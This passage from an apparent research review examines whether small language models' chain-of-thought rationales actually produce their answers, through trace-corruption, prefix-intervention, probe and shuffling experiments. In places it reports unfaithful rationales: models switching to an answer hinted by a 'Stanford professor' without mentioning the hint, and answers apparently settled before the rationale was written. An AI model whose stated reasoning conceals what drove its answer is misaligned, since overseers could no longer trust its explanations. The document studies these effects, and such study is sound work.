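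These 384 traces reached the right answer despite a wrong step. In 377 of them, a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of those, the substitution made no difference to the value, as when a trace used the number of cells in an owl instead of the number of organs and both were zero. In another 119, the trace later multiplied the wrong value by zero. The other 24 errors cancelled out, happened to give the right answer, or affected a value that the trace never used again.

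In most of these cases, the model made a mistake that happened to be harmless, and the answer still followed from the written numbers. A right answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the steps are valid, but these cases are not evidence that the model found the answer in some other way. Harmless mistakes like these are also unusually common in iGSM, where there are only 23 possible values and about 15% of answers are zero. With larger numbers, the same mistakes would more often lead to wrong answers.

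Most of the invalid traces that failed a surface check could not be parsed. One used an undefined capital U, where a lowercase u stood for zero. None of the 750 traces contained an arithmetic error.

Puduppully and colleagues used the same recipe as Ye and colleagues, but their model gave a right answer with a valid trace on only 39.7% of the 23-operation problems, far below the 76.8% originally reported. Doubling the training raised the share only to 41.3%. The figure of 31.6% cannot apply to the original model, because if 76.8% of its solutions were fully valid, at most 23.2% of its right answers could have had invalid traces, even if it never gave a wrong answer. The direction of the trend is better supported than its size. In all three of Puduppully and colleagues' own runs, between 29% and 32% of right answers at 23 operations had invalid traces.

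A valid trace is still much more likely to lead to a right answer than an invalid one. By Puduppully and colleagues' counts, 94% of valid traces at 23 operations led to a right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. But checking validity requires the problem's full dependency structure, and anyone who has that can compute the answer directly.

### Training on damaged traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces they had corrupted, always followed by the right answer. In one version, each problem came with a trace from a different problem. In others, they shuffled all the tokens in the first part of the trace together and left the remaining sentences intact. They trained another model to give the answer without a trace.

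| What the model learned to write before the answer | 15 operations, % correct | 20 operations, % correct | 23 operations, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid trace | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| The first 10% of sentences shuffled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| The first 30% shuffled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| The first 50% shuffled | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| The first 75% shuffled | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everything shuffled | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
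| Another problem's trace | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so anything close to that is as good as nothing.

The gap between the first and last rows strongly supports stepwise computation. With 15 operations, a valid trace raises accuracy from 24.7% to 98.8%. With 20, the model barely beats a constant guess without a valid trace but solves most of the problems with one.

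Across all problems of up to 15 operations, the model that wrote swapped traces got 82% right, while the model with no trace got 88%. Most of these problems are short, and 12 layers are apparently enough to solve them internally. The swapped-trace model correctly answered nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. Its trace didn't help at any length. This counts against the extra-processing account on this task, since another problem's trace provides plenty of additional tokens.

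Shuffling 10% of the sentences did no measurable harm, but none of the resulting traces was valid. The checker rejects any trace it can't parse, so one garbled block at the start is enough for it to reject the whole trace, even if the rest is sound. At this setting, about four-fifths of the tokens were still in their proper place.

The garbled block also contained information that the model used. In one right answer from the 30% model, two readable steps used the correct values 13 and 22 for quantities that only the block had dealt with. In another problem, the model took a 5 from the block where it needed a 19, and the error led to a wrong answer. This resembles the private code that Levy and colleagues described as a possibility. The model can probably work out the first few quantities internally, writes them down in a jumble, and needs orderly steps only for the rest. That would also explain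 why accuracy collapses as the jumble grows.

The fully shuffled row does not refute self-grounding, even though the right words and numbers in random order did worse than no trace. The model had to write the shuffled trace itself, and it can't write a correct intermediate value at a random early point unless it has already worked that value out. The models with 75% or more shuffled also mostly failed to stop writing on the longer problems, so many of their failures were visible breakdowns with no answer.

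### Asking about a different quantity

The argument from minimal solutions has a weak point, because the training solutions were all minimal too. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, it did the same. At 15 operations, only 40.2% of its traces were minimal, and 37.8% of the problems had no unnecessary quantities to leave out. Short solutions are therefore at least partly imitation. They are also not clearly better. At 23 operations, the model trained on full traces answered 68.7% of problems correctly, more than any of the team's models trained on minimal traces, though it did worse at 15 and 20.

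Standard iGSM problems also make planning look easier than it is. The question always asks for the last quantity in the chain, the only one that nothing else depends on. A model that just computed towards the end of the chain would leave out the walruses without considering what the question needs.

To separate the two, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity, as Ye and colleagues had done. In the manatee problem, the new question might be about salivary glands. Step 3 then gives the answer, so steps 4 and 5 are unnecessary. On 20-operation problems, the share of right answers with at least one unnecessary step rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. On larger problems with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities in the answers belonged to the original question's chain, although that chain supplied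 only 18% to 28% of the unnecessary quantities available.

Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimal solutions are a product of how iGSM poses its questions. The errors do show that the model tends to continue towards the end of the chain. But a model that only did this would have added unnecessary steps to most of its traces, and more than 90% remained minimal even in the larger problems. Ye and colleagues saw similar unnecessary steps and attributed them to faulty planning, because their probe had usually marked the same quantities as necessary. The two explanations are compatible. The model seems to select steps according to the question, but with a bias towards the end of the chain because the training questions always asked about it.

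### Mazes where irrelevant traces help

Another problem's trace was useless in iGSM, but *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a maze it can be as good as the problem's own trace. The study trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid.

The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and gives each a score f = g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It repeatedly closes the cell with the lowest score and adds that cell's open neighbours to the list. The trace records every addition and closure, so a program can replay the search and flag the first illegal move.

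| Training text before the path | 380M model, familiar mazes, % correct | 380M model, mazes with long corridors, % correct | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes, % correct | Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| The right trace | 79.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Another maze's trace | 83.3 | 52.6 | 98.0 | 76.6 |

The 380-million-parameter model's results depended heavily on whether it had a trace, but hardly at all on what the trace contained. On a more open type of maze with loops, models trained on swapped traces scored 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on the correct ones.

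Puduppully and colleagues suggest that swapped traces help here and not in iGSM because harder iGSM problems need more consecutive operations, while the unfamiliar mazes only change the layout of a grid of the same size. This fits the previous section's depth argument, in which extra positions help with work that a model can do in parallel. The gain may instead come during training, because predicting any A* trace teaches a new model how cells in a grid relate to one another, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

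The results for Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model that Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned, partly contradict their other results, though they describe them as largely consistent. Swapped traces were slightly worse than no trace, while correct traces raised accuracy on long corridors by 21 points, and every correct path there came with a valid trace. They note that Qwen may have seen mazes in pretraining and needed only to learn the answer format. If so, irrelevant traces may help mainly when a model is learning a task from scratch.

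Validity declines on harder problems in both the mazes and iGSM. In a separate test with fewer training examples, 87.9% of the 380-million-parameter model's correct paths had a valid trace at familiar search lengths, compared with 51.8% at the longest.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final path did not reliably make traces more valid. It raised the accuracy of the model trained on open mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on the first maze type, accuracy rose and validity stayed at about 98%. Validity could likewise fall or hold steady in small reasoning models whose training rewards mainly the final answer.

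### Whether to call it reasoning

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop calling a model's intermediate text "reasoning". They accept that the text improves answers and may sometimes be readable as an argument. But they say this readability may be an accident of the training data, so users shouldn't rely on it when deciding whether to trust an answer. In their own experiment, people who saw a model's trace became more likely to accept its answer, whether or not the answer was right. They recommend checking the solution itself rather than the trace.

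As an alternative, they suggest viewing the trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, a useful addition PA is any text for which

P(the model solves T given T + PA) > P(the model solves T given T alone)

This definition doesn't require PA to make sense to a reader. Both a valid derivation and a string of gibberish can satisfy it, so the definition restates the fact that rationales help without explaining which property makes them help.

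Much of the evidence comes from the same group, since Kambhampati is also an author of both the maze study and the iGSM re-examination. It supports the practical advice well, but gives less support to the further recommendation that researchers stop looking for meaning in the text, because in iGSM, replacing a meaningful trace with a well-formed but irrelevant one cut accuracy at 15 operations from 98.8% to 19.9%.

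Another group at Kambhampati's university makes a broader claim. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that rationales work only on problems close to the training data. They trained models to apply two operations to strings of letters. F1 shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Applying F1 to APPL gives NCCY, and applying F2 to NCCY gives CCYN.

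Two operations, F1 and F2, can form four two-step combinations. Models trained on three of them solved every case from those three but only 0.01% of cases from the fourth. When the missing combination was F1 twice, the model would correctly apply F1 to turn APPL into NCCY but then tend to apply F2, because F1 had never followed F1 in training. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and often added or dropped letters to make four.

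In another test, models that had learned only F1 followed by F2 had to do F2 followed by F1. They got every answer right, but all their steps were wrong for the requested order. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the models had written a sound derivation for the order they knew, and the answer still followed from the steps, as with the harmless errors in iGSM. Zhao and colleagues instead treat the result as a sign of unfaithful pattern-matching.

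Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem, which bounds the expected error on test problems:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible error on one problem, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Because this is only an upper bound, it doesn't show that the error rises with Δ. If the test problems are all longer than any in training, then Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The bound therefore can't be used to predict the error on the longer iGSM problems, many of which the models solved.

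The contrast with iGSM suggests that breadth of training matters a lot. Training on millions of varied problems favors learning a general rule for combining operations far more than training on three combinations does. Zhao and colleagues' results also support this, since adding examples of the missing combination, at a share of only about 0.015%, quickly fixed the failure.

The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, replies that such toy experiments reveal little about real reasoning models. He objects, among other things, that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason at all. The current version of the paper largely addresses this objection, reporting similar failures in models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and in fine-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Most of these models count as small in this report,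 so the results are relevant here whatever they imply for a 100-billion-parameter model. As a later section describes, ordinary models of 7 to 9 billion parameters also produce flawed reasoning behind right answers.

These models differ in more than size from a small model that someone would actually use, though. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on letter strings is still narrow. VibeThinker-3B is the same size, but its training was far broader, and the contest problems it solves have many possible approaches.

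Goedecke also objects that following a fixed procedure is computation, and that reasoning requires a way to notice a wrong turn and try something else. Real reasoning models do this with phrases like "wait" and "actually". The maze traces partly answer this objection, because A* regularly leaves one branch to explore another, but neither they nor the iGSM traces have a way to take back a mistaken entry. He adds that people also rely on templates and do worse outside their own field, so a fair test would need a human comparison. That comparison matters for whether the word "reasoning" is deserved, but not for whether a step is valid.

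Only the objection about changing course still limits what these experiments can show about current small models. GPT-OSS-20B openly corrected most of the errors that Kang and colleagues planted in its sums, and a model trained to do the same might repair many of the slips that made iGSM traces invalid. Testing such a model would also require a different checker, because the present one rejects a trace for a single wrong step, even if the model later corrected it.

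## Does the answer depend on the steps, on the last number written, or on an earlier decision?

In the iGSM and maze experiments, researchers trained new models on damaged traces. Researchers use prefix interventions to find out how an existing model uses a rationale. In the versions below, they add the marker for a final answer right after the edited rationale, so the model can't write further steps before answering. These interventions therefore test only the readout, p(a|x,r), and not how the model writes a rationale.

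### Correct steps, wrong last number

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, Liu kept only the GSM8K questions that the model had already solved with its own rationale, between 228 and 335 of 500. Liu then supplied human-written rationales.

Liu corrupted a number by raising or lowering it by about 30%, or by 1 if it was small. The table shows each edit applied to the letter problem from the first section.

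| Rationale supplied | The letter problem's version | Qwen 1.5B, % correct | Llama 1B, % correct | Gemma 2B, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 × 2 = 6, 6 × 2 = 12, 12 × 52 = 624 | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| All numbers corrupted except the right answer | 4 × 3 = 5, 5 × 3 = 9, 9 × 67 = 624 | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| All numbers corrupted | 4 × 3 = 5, 5 × 3 = 9, 9 × 67 = 811 | 7.9 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
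| Correct steps, wrong final number | 3 × 2 = 6, 6 × 2 = 12, 12 × 52 = 811 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Final number removed | 3 × 2 = 6, 6 × 2 = 12 | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| None | – | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Corrupting every intermediate number barely reduced Qwen's and Llama's accuracy as long as the correct final number remained. When the steps were correct but the final number was wrong, both models repeated the wrong number more than 90% of the time.

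The steps still carry information. When the final number was removed from the rationale, Qwen solved 39.9% of the problems, compared with 10.6% with no rationale. Most of the problems needed only one more operation, as the letter problem does once the model has "12 pages a week". Qwen solved 45% of those and 23% of the ones that needed more. These figures probably understate how much the steps help, because the answer marker forces the model to give the result of 12 × 52 immediately, whereas it would normally write out the multiplication.

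The models give the last number written as their answer mainly when it looks like an answer. Liu took rationales that ended with the right answer and added a wrong number in different wordings. After "Therefore, the answer is 811", Qwen answered 811 in 89% of cases and Llama in 88%. After a remark that it "should be 811", the figures were 77% and 85%. They fell to 45% and 26% when the number stood alone, and to 21% and 34% after "Note: 811". This pattern is close to what self-grounding predicts.

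The position of the step containing the answer also matters. When Liu shuffled the other steps but left that one at the end, Qwen's and Llama's accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. On longer problems, Qwen was right 61% of the time with that step at the front, 69% with it three-quarters of the way through, and 99% with it last.

Liu also looked for the copying inside the network. Attention heads are the components that fetch information from earlier tokens. Switching off the five Llama heads that attended most to the answer cut accuracy from 99% to 79%, while switching off random sets of five had no effect on average. In Qwen, switching off the equivalent five made no difference, and Liu had to switch off 17 heads to roughly halve accuracy.

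### Copying an answer after computing it

The same pattern appears when the models write freely. Over all 500 problems, the final answer matched the last number in the model's own rationale 96% to 97% of the time. The answer was right in more than 99% of cases when that number was right, and in only 0.4% to 3% when it was not. Among wrong answers, 94.5% matched the last number for Qwen, 95.7% for Llama and 90.5% for Gemma.

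If a model computes first and then writes, its wrong answers can match the last number written just as reliably. A model that miscalculates 6 × 2 as 14 but makes no further mistakes will write 14 × 52 = 728 and answer 728. Liu treats the match as evidence against such a model, arguing that its errors would be spread over other numbers too. But a model can copy the last number into its answer and still have done the calculation.

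The free-writing result therefore shows where the errors occur, but not why. Once the model has written its last number, the answer is almost settled, and the readout rarely corrects a wrong answer or makes a right one wrong. Liu makes no claim about how the model arrived at that number.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tested the writing stage more directly. Garcia had Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B each write rationales for 200 GSM8K problems, then cut each rationale off after every step and asked the model for an answer.

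| Point at which the model had to answer | Qwen2.5-3B, % correct | Qwen2.5-7B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before any step | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After step 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After step 2 | 14 | 8 |
| After step 3 | 27 | 14 |
| After the whole rationale | 56 | 49 |

Fewer than 5% of the correct final answers were available after the first step. This is strong evidence that the steps in arithmetic don't merely explain an answer already reached, at least when the answer is right.

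The exact figures are less certain, because Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured 90% accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with a rationale and 20% without one. Garcia's set-up apparently lost many answers that the model could have given. Even so, the rise from 20% to 90% means that most of the model's correct answers depend on the rationale.

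A model that cannot state an answer may still have computed something towards it. Mehrafarin and Konstas took the model's internal values at each token of a rationale and inserted them into a run that had to answer immediately. Averaged over 25 tasks, 17% of these insertions gave the right answer in Llama-3.1-8B and 28% in Qwen2.5-7B. Some of these right answers came from rationales that ended in a wrong one, so the network can hold useful information that never reaches the final line.

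It is harder to say how often this happens. Many of the tasks offer only two or three options, and a rationale of about 200 tokens gives many chances to hit the right one by luck. The researchers also used the successful and unsuccessful insertions to build an adjustment for each question, which raised Llama's average accuracy without a rationale from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% with a rationale. But they needed the right answers to sort the insertions, so the result shows that such an adjustment exists, but not that the model could find it.

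### Gemma, larger models and other tasks

Gemma's figures in Liu's first experiment are hard to interpret. It answered only 60.4% of problems correctly from an intact rationale, although an appendix gives 99.7% for what appears to be the same measurement. On 196 problems where Gemma handled the format, it gave an added wrong answer only 12% to 19% of the time. When Liu replaced the final number instead of adding another after it, Gemma repeated the wrong number in 57% of cases. Gemma may have made fewer errors with the added number because the right answer was still in the text.

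Two larger models also usually did not copy added wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B copied them 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5% and 32%, depending on how the wrong number was chosen. Both still depended on the right answer appearing somewhere in the rationale. Qwen2.5-7B was right 95% of the time when Liu corrupted everything else, and 1% when Liu corrupted the answer too. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose about 20 points when the intermediate numbers were also correct, whereas the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy barely rose.

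Garcia kept the correct steps and replaced only the closing "The answer is" line with a wrong one. Models of this size were much less resistant to the change.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Repeated the wrong final answer, % | Correct from the question alone, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 63 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 100 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 98 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 73 | 0 |
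| Phi-4 | 14 | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 48 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.8 | 1 | 30 |

Liu's 9.5% and Garcia's 100% are for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the gap probably comes from wording and scoring. Garcia's figure was 59% with a milder ending. The 100% also includes replies that put a minus sign before the wrong number, and exact matches alone came to 30%. However, none of the replies was correct, so the wrong line hurt accuracy even when the model didn't copy the number exactly. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header above the question, Qwen2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time.

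Garcia also varied the steps and the closing line independently. With corrupted steps and a correct closing line, Qwen2.5-3B was correct 95% of the time. With correct steps and a wrong closing line, it was correct 40% of the time, and when both were wrong, it was correct 2% of the time. The closing line matters more, but the difference between 40% and 2% comes from the steps. Qwen3-8B's results were similar, at 98.7%, 35.3% and 4.7%.

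The effect also appeared when Qwen2.5-3B had written the steps itself. The model followed a wrong closing line after those steps 69% of the time.

Outside arithmetic, the order of the steps matters more. Liu shuffled the steps in two tasks where the answer is one of three letters, so guessing gives 33.3%. In logical deduction, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 39.5% for Qwen and from 43.1% to 9.2% for Llama. In tracking swapped objects, it fell from 88.7% to 58.5% for Qwen and from 71.9% to 35.9% for Llama. On GSM8K, the three models kept 68% to 87% of the rationale's benefit after shuffling. Liu expected this difference because rationales in the two letter-answer tasks have no final number to copy, but those tasks also differ from GSM8K in other ways.

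Copying also occurs when the answers are words. On 150 common-sense questions of this kind, Garcia found that the final answer matched a wrong closing line 76% of the time.

### Answers that never change

If the model has instead settled on an answer before it starts writing, it should give the same answer no matter when an experimenter interrupts it.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, inserted the marker that ends the thinking after every sentence of a model's reasoning and recorded the answer that followed. For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed in only 32% of queries and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. That average differs greatly between tasks.

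| Task | Answer never changed, Qwen3-4B, % | Qwen3-8B, % | Qwen3-14B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6 | 50.5 | 55.4 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 60.1 | 68.5 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4 | 20.8 | 18.2 |

The paper's title fits tool choice very well but mathematics badly. About four in five of Qwen3-4B's numeric answers changed at least once. Even if we ignore brief flips that soon reversed, only 23.5% never changed.

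In mathematics, Qwen3-4B still wrote about 850 tokens after its answer last changed, 43% of the rationale. Datta and colleagues call such text redundant, and they cut about 500 tokens per query, with a loss of less than 2% in accuracy, by training a small classifier to decide when to stop. But the model may be using some of the extra text to check its answer. A check that confirms a right answer doesn't change it, so the experiment would count that check as redundant.

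Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared only the models' answers before and after the rationale, using multiple-choice questions on common sense and graduate-level science and from law-school admission tests. The answer changed in 25% of cases for instruction-tuned models of 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, in 24% for two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, and in 65% for models of 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

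Part of that 65% comes from a low baseline. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 20% without a rationale, the same as guessing, and 66% with one. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 82% without a rationale and 80% with one. The distilled model needs its rationale, but perhaps because its training left it unable to answer such questions directly. Writing a rationale didn't improve Qwen2.5-7B's score on this test, so its rationales there could be entirely after-the-fact explanations.

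Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer as they added each step. It was mostly flat in instruction-tuned models and rose in distilled ones, often sharply at the last step. (A later section covers whether that rise makes models overconfident.) They acknowledge that a flat probability only suggests the answer was decided before the steps, since a model might consider the alternatives and return to its original choice.

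A rationale can also influence the answer without accurately explaining it. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured some option, the distilled 7- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes switched to that option without mentioning the professor. Even so, the probability they assigned to the suggested answer often rose as the rationale went on.

### Predicting the answer from internal values

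A model may already lean towards an answer that it does not yet give when interrupted. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such leanings in five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For questions with two possible answers, they averaged the internal values at the last token before the rationale, once over the cases where the model went on to answer "yes" and once over those where it answered "no". They used the difference between the two averages as a probe and measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

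On spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, the probe scored at least 0.988 for every model. On logical deduction, it scored only 0.688 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.878 for Gemma-2-9B. On judging whether statements about sport were plausible, it scored 0.808 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.961 for Qwen2.5-7B. The smaller models' answers therefore seem less settled before they write.

That does not always mean the rationale helps them more. On logical deduction, a rationale raised Gemma-2-9B from 65.4% to 89.6% but left Gemma-2-2B at about 62%. The small model's answers may have been hard to predict simply because they were erratic.

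A probe might pick up a feature of the question, such as rudeness, that tends to lead to a particular answer, so a good probe score doesn't prove a decision either. Cox and colleagues tested this by pushing the model's internal values along the probe's direction, which flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. In one case, the altered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew its conclusion from that. But the push continued at every token of the rationale, so the test shows that the direction affects the answer without showing that the model had decided before writing.

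A misleading rationale can overturn an early commitment. Although replacing the rationale with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, a misleading rationale flipped more than half the answers in every model on the anachronism task, where the probes were nearly perfect.

### A test of causal bypass

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, make a stronger claim, that answers often bypass the rationale altogether. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they replaced the internal values at the rationale's tokens with values from a run without the rationale. They then measured D, the fall in the log-probability of the answer, and C, the fall when they did the same to equally many tokens elsewhere. The rationale's influence is

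influence = (D − C) / (D + C)

or zero if C is larger than D. If the swap lowers the log-probability by 3 and the control lowers it by 1, the influence is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

The influence was zero on both factual questions, between 0 and 0.125 on three arithmetic problems, and 0, 0.367 and 0.564 on three logic problems. This order is plausible because a model can recall that Paris is the capital of France without any working, while comparing three people's ages takes some.

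However, these results are very weak evidence of bypass in arithmetic. The experiment used only eight prompts, all with hand-written rationales, and every prompt already contained the final answer, even in the version without a rationale. The model also gave "120" a log-probability of about −21 after worked steps that end in 120, which is a probability of less than one in a billion if the logarithm is natural. The experiment is therefore very unlikely to have measured how the model would normally answer.

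Extending the test to two public question sets, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA, again showed almost no influence. The TruthfulQA version used random noise instead of values from another run. Mehrafarin and Konstas provide some independent support for the StrategyQA result in larger models. A rationale raised accuracy on StrategyQA by only 5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 70 and 76 points on GSM8K.

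### Where small models lean on the text more

Models of different sizes differ most clearly in how they use a finished rationale. In Garcia's experiment, when the steps were correct but the last line was wrong, models with 3 to 8 billion parameters followed the last line in most cases. This happened less often at 14 billion parameters and almost never at 32 billion. The largest model also solved 30% of the problems from the question alone, so it had another source for the right answer. The small models' greater dependence on the text is partly a weakness, because they depend most on the line that is easiest to get wrong.

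There is a similar difference on some multiple-choice tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that on reading comprehension from the law-school test, writing a rationale raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 17% to 62%, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 86% with or without one. But on CommonsenseQA, the larger model also started near chance, at 19%, and rose to 86% with a rationale. Datta and colleagues saw no consistent trend with size in how early answers settle, and the share of numeric answers that never changed was nearly the same at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

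## Which words of a rationale carry the benefit?

Outside arithmetic, a rationale often contains no final number to copy, yet it can still raise accuracy. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) rearranged finished rationales to find out which of their properties help.

### Shuffling a finished rationale

A generator model writes a rationale for each question. A probe model, sometimes the same one, then receives the question and the rationale, formatted as the probe's own earlier reply, and must answer immediately. Because the rationale is otherwise fixed, any change in accuracy after an edit must come from the edit. Like the prefix interventions in the previous section, this tests only the readout, p(a|x,r).

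Wang and Wei shuffled the rationales at several scales. Sentence shuffling changes the order of the sentences but leaves each one intact, while word shuffling shuffles all the words. For scales in between, they cut the text into consecutive blocks of n words and shuffled the blocks. With n = 3, the start of the letter rationale breaks into "3 × 2", "= 6 pages", "each time, 6", "× 2 =" and "12 pages a".

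The table shows one pairing's results on 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of academic multiple-choice questions with up to ten options.

| Text given to the probe | % correct | Share of the intact rationale's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 49.9 | 0% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6 | 57% |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3 | 83% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5 | 98% |
| Intact rationale | 84.2 | 100% |

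To measure how much local word order matters, Wang and Wei define the gap recovery of a block size n as

GR(n) = (Acc(n) − Acc(WS)) / (Acc(SS) − Acc(WS))

where Acc is accuracy, WS is word shuffling and SS is sentence shuffling. A value of 0 means the blocks are no better than jumbled words, and 1 means they are as good as whole sentences. Here GR(3) = (78.3 − 69.6)/(83.5 − 69.6) = 8.7/13.9 ≈ 0.63. Two-word blocks gave 75.9% accuracy and a gap recovery of 0.45, so three words is the smallest block that recovers half the gap. In all eight pairings, two or three words were enough on MMLU-Pro. The formula leaves out the largest single gain in the table, the 19.7 points from the jumbled words alone.

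These results probably don't come from small models. The eight pairings come from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, and the main text labels them by letter without giving sizes. An earlier version of the study used Qwen2.5-14B, the closed model GPT-4o-mini, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time.

Wang and Wei conclude that a fixed rationale helps mainly through its words and their close neighbours, which they call local co-occurrence activation. This is a form of self-grounding, but it describes only how the probe uses the text. The generator had to produce those words first, and a jumbled letter rationale still contains 624. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that in multi-step arithmetic, models compute intermediate answers as they write. An experiment that starts from a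 finished rationale can't detect this computation.

Two of the pairings probably use the same probe with different generators, because without a rationale they scored 27.9% and 28.0% on MMLU-Pro, and both scored 50.1% on the medical questions in MedQA. With intact rationales, one scored 62.2% on MMLU-Pro and the other 82.9%. Shuffling the words reduced this gap from about 21 points to 6. If the probe was the same, most of the better generator's advantage came from how it combined words rather than which words it used.

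### What the controls exclude

To test whether the probe was just copying a stated answer, Wang and Wei removed every sentence like "the answer is C". These sentences made up 3% to 11% of the words. Accuracy did not detectably change on MMLU-Pro or MedQA, and fell by about half a point on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Accuracy fell smoothly as they cut more text from the end, so the useful material was spread through the rationale rather than concentrated in a closing summary.

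Even when a rationale didn't state an answer, the probe could have chosen the option that shared the most words with it. Removing words that also appeared in the correct option reduced the gain only slightly. Replacing them with words from a wrong option reduced it more, but the probe then chose that wrong option only about 6% to 8% of the time. Matching words to options therefore explains little of the gain.

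Wang and Wei also replaced the rationales with Wikipedia passages on the same topics. These gave almost no gain, so general topical context cannot explain the rationales' benefit. The result also counts against the extra-processing account, because the passages added about as many tokens as the rationales did.

Finally, language models' general ability to read scrambled text isn't enough to explain the result. When Wang and Wei shuffled the question instead, with no rationale present, the probe needed much larger blocks to recover. However, rationales tend to be more repetitive than questions, so a broken phrase may do less damage in a rationale. The control doesn't separate the effect of that repetition from anything special about reasoning text.

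The effect of local word order can also be measured inside the network. For one pairing, Wang and Wei ran the probe on the fully shuffled words and replaced its internal values with those from the run with three-word blocks. Doing this at any layer from 4 to 12 recovered most of the difference in how strongly the probe favoured the right answer, while doing it at later layers recovered much less. The second and third words of each block contributed more than the first, which makes sense because the first word follows an unrelated word, while the other two still follow their original neighbours.

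### Why the last number mattered more in arithmetic

These results may be compatible with the finding that models of 1 to 2 billion parameters usually copy the last number in an arithmetic rationale. Wang and Wei only moved words around, whereas Liu replaced correct numbers with wrong ones. Shuffling the sentences leaves the right answer in the text, so a model could still do well either by picking out that answer or by drawing on phrases throughout the text.

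The tasks also differed. Wang and Wei's control removed the answer statements from multiple-choice rationales, so it does not rule out copying in mathematics. On MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the pairing in the table above scored 11.8% without a rationale, 36.8% with shuffled words, 57.3% with three-word blocks, 65.7% with five-word blocks and 70.8% with shuffled sentences. Larger blocks may help partly because they restore phrases such as "answer is 624". Liu found that models copied a number much more often when the wording presented it as the answer.

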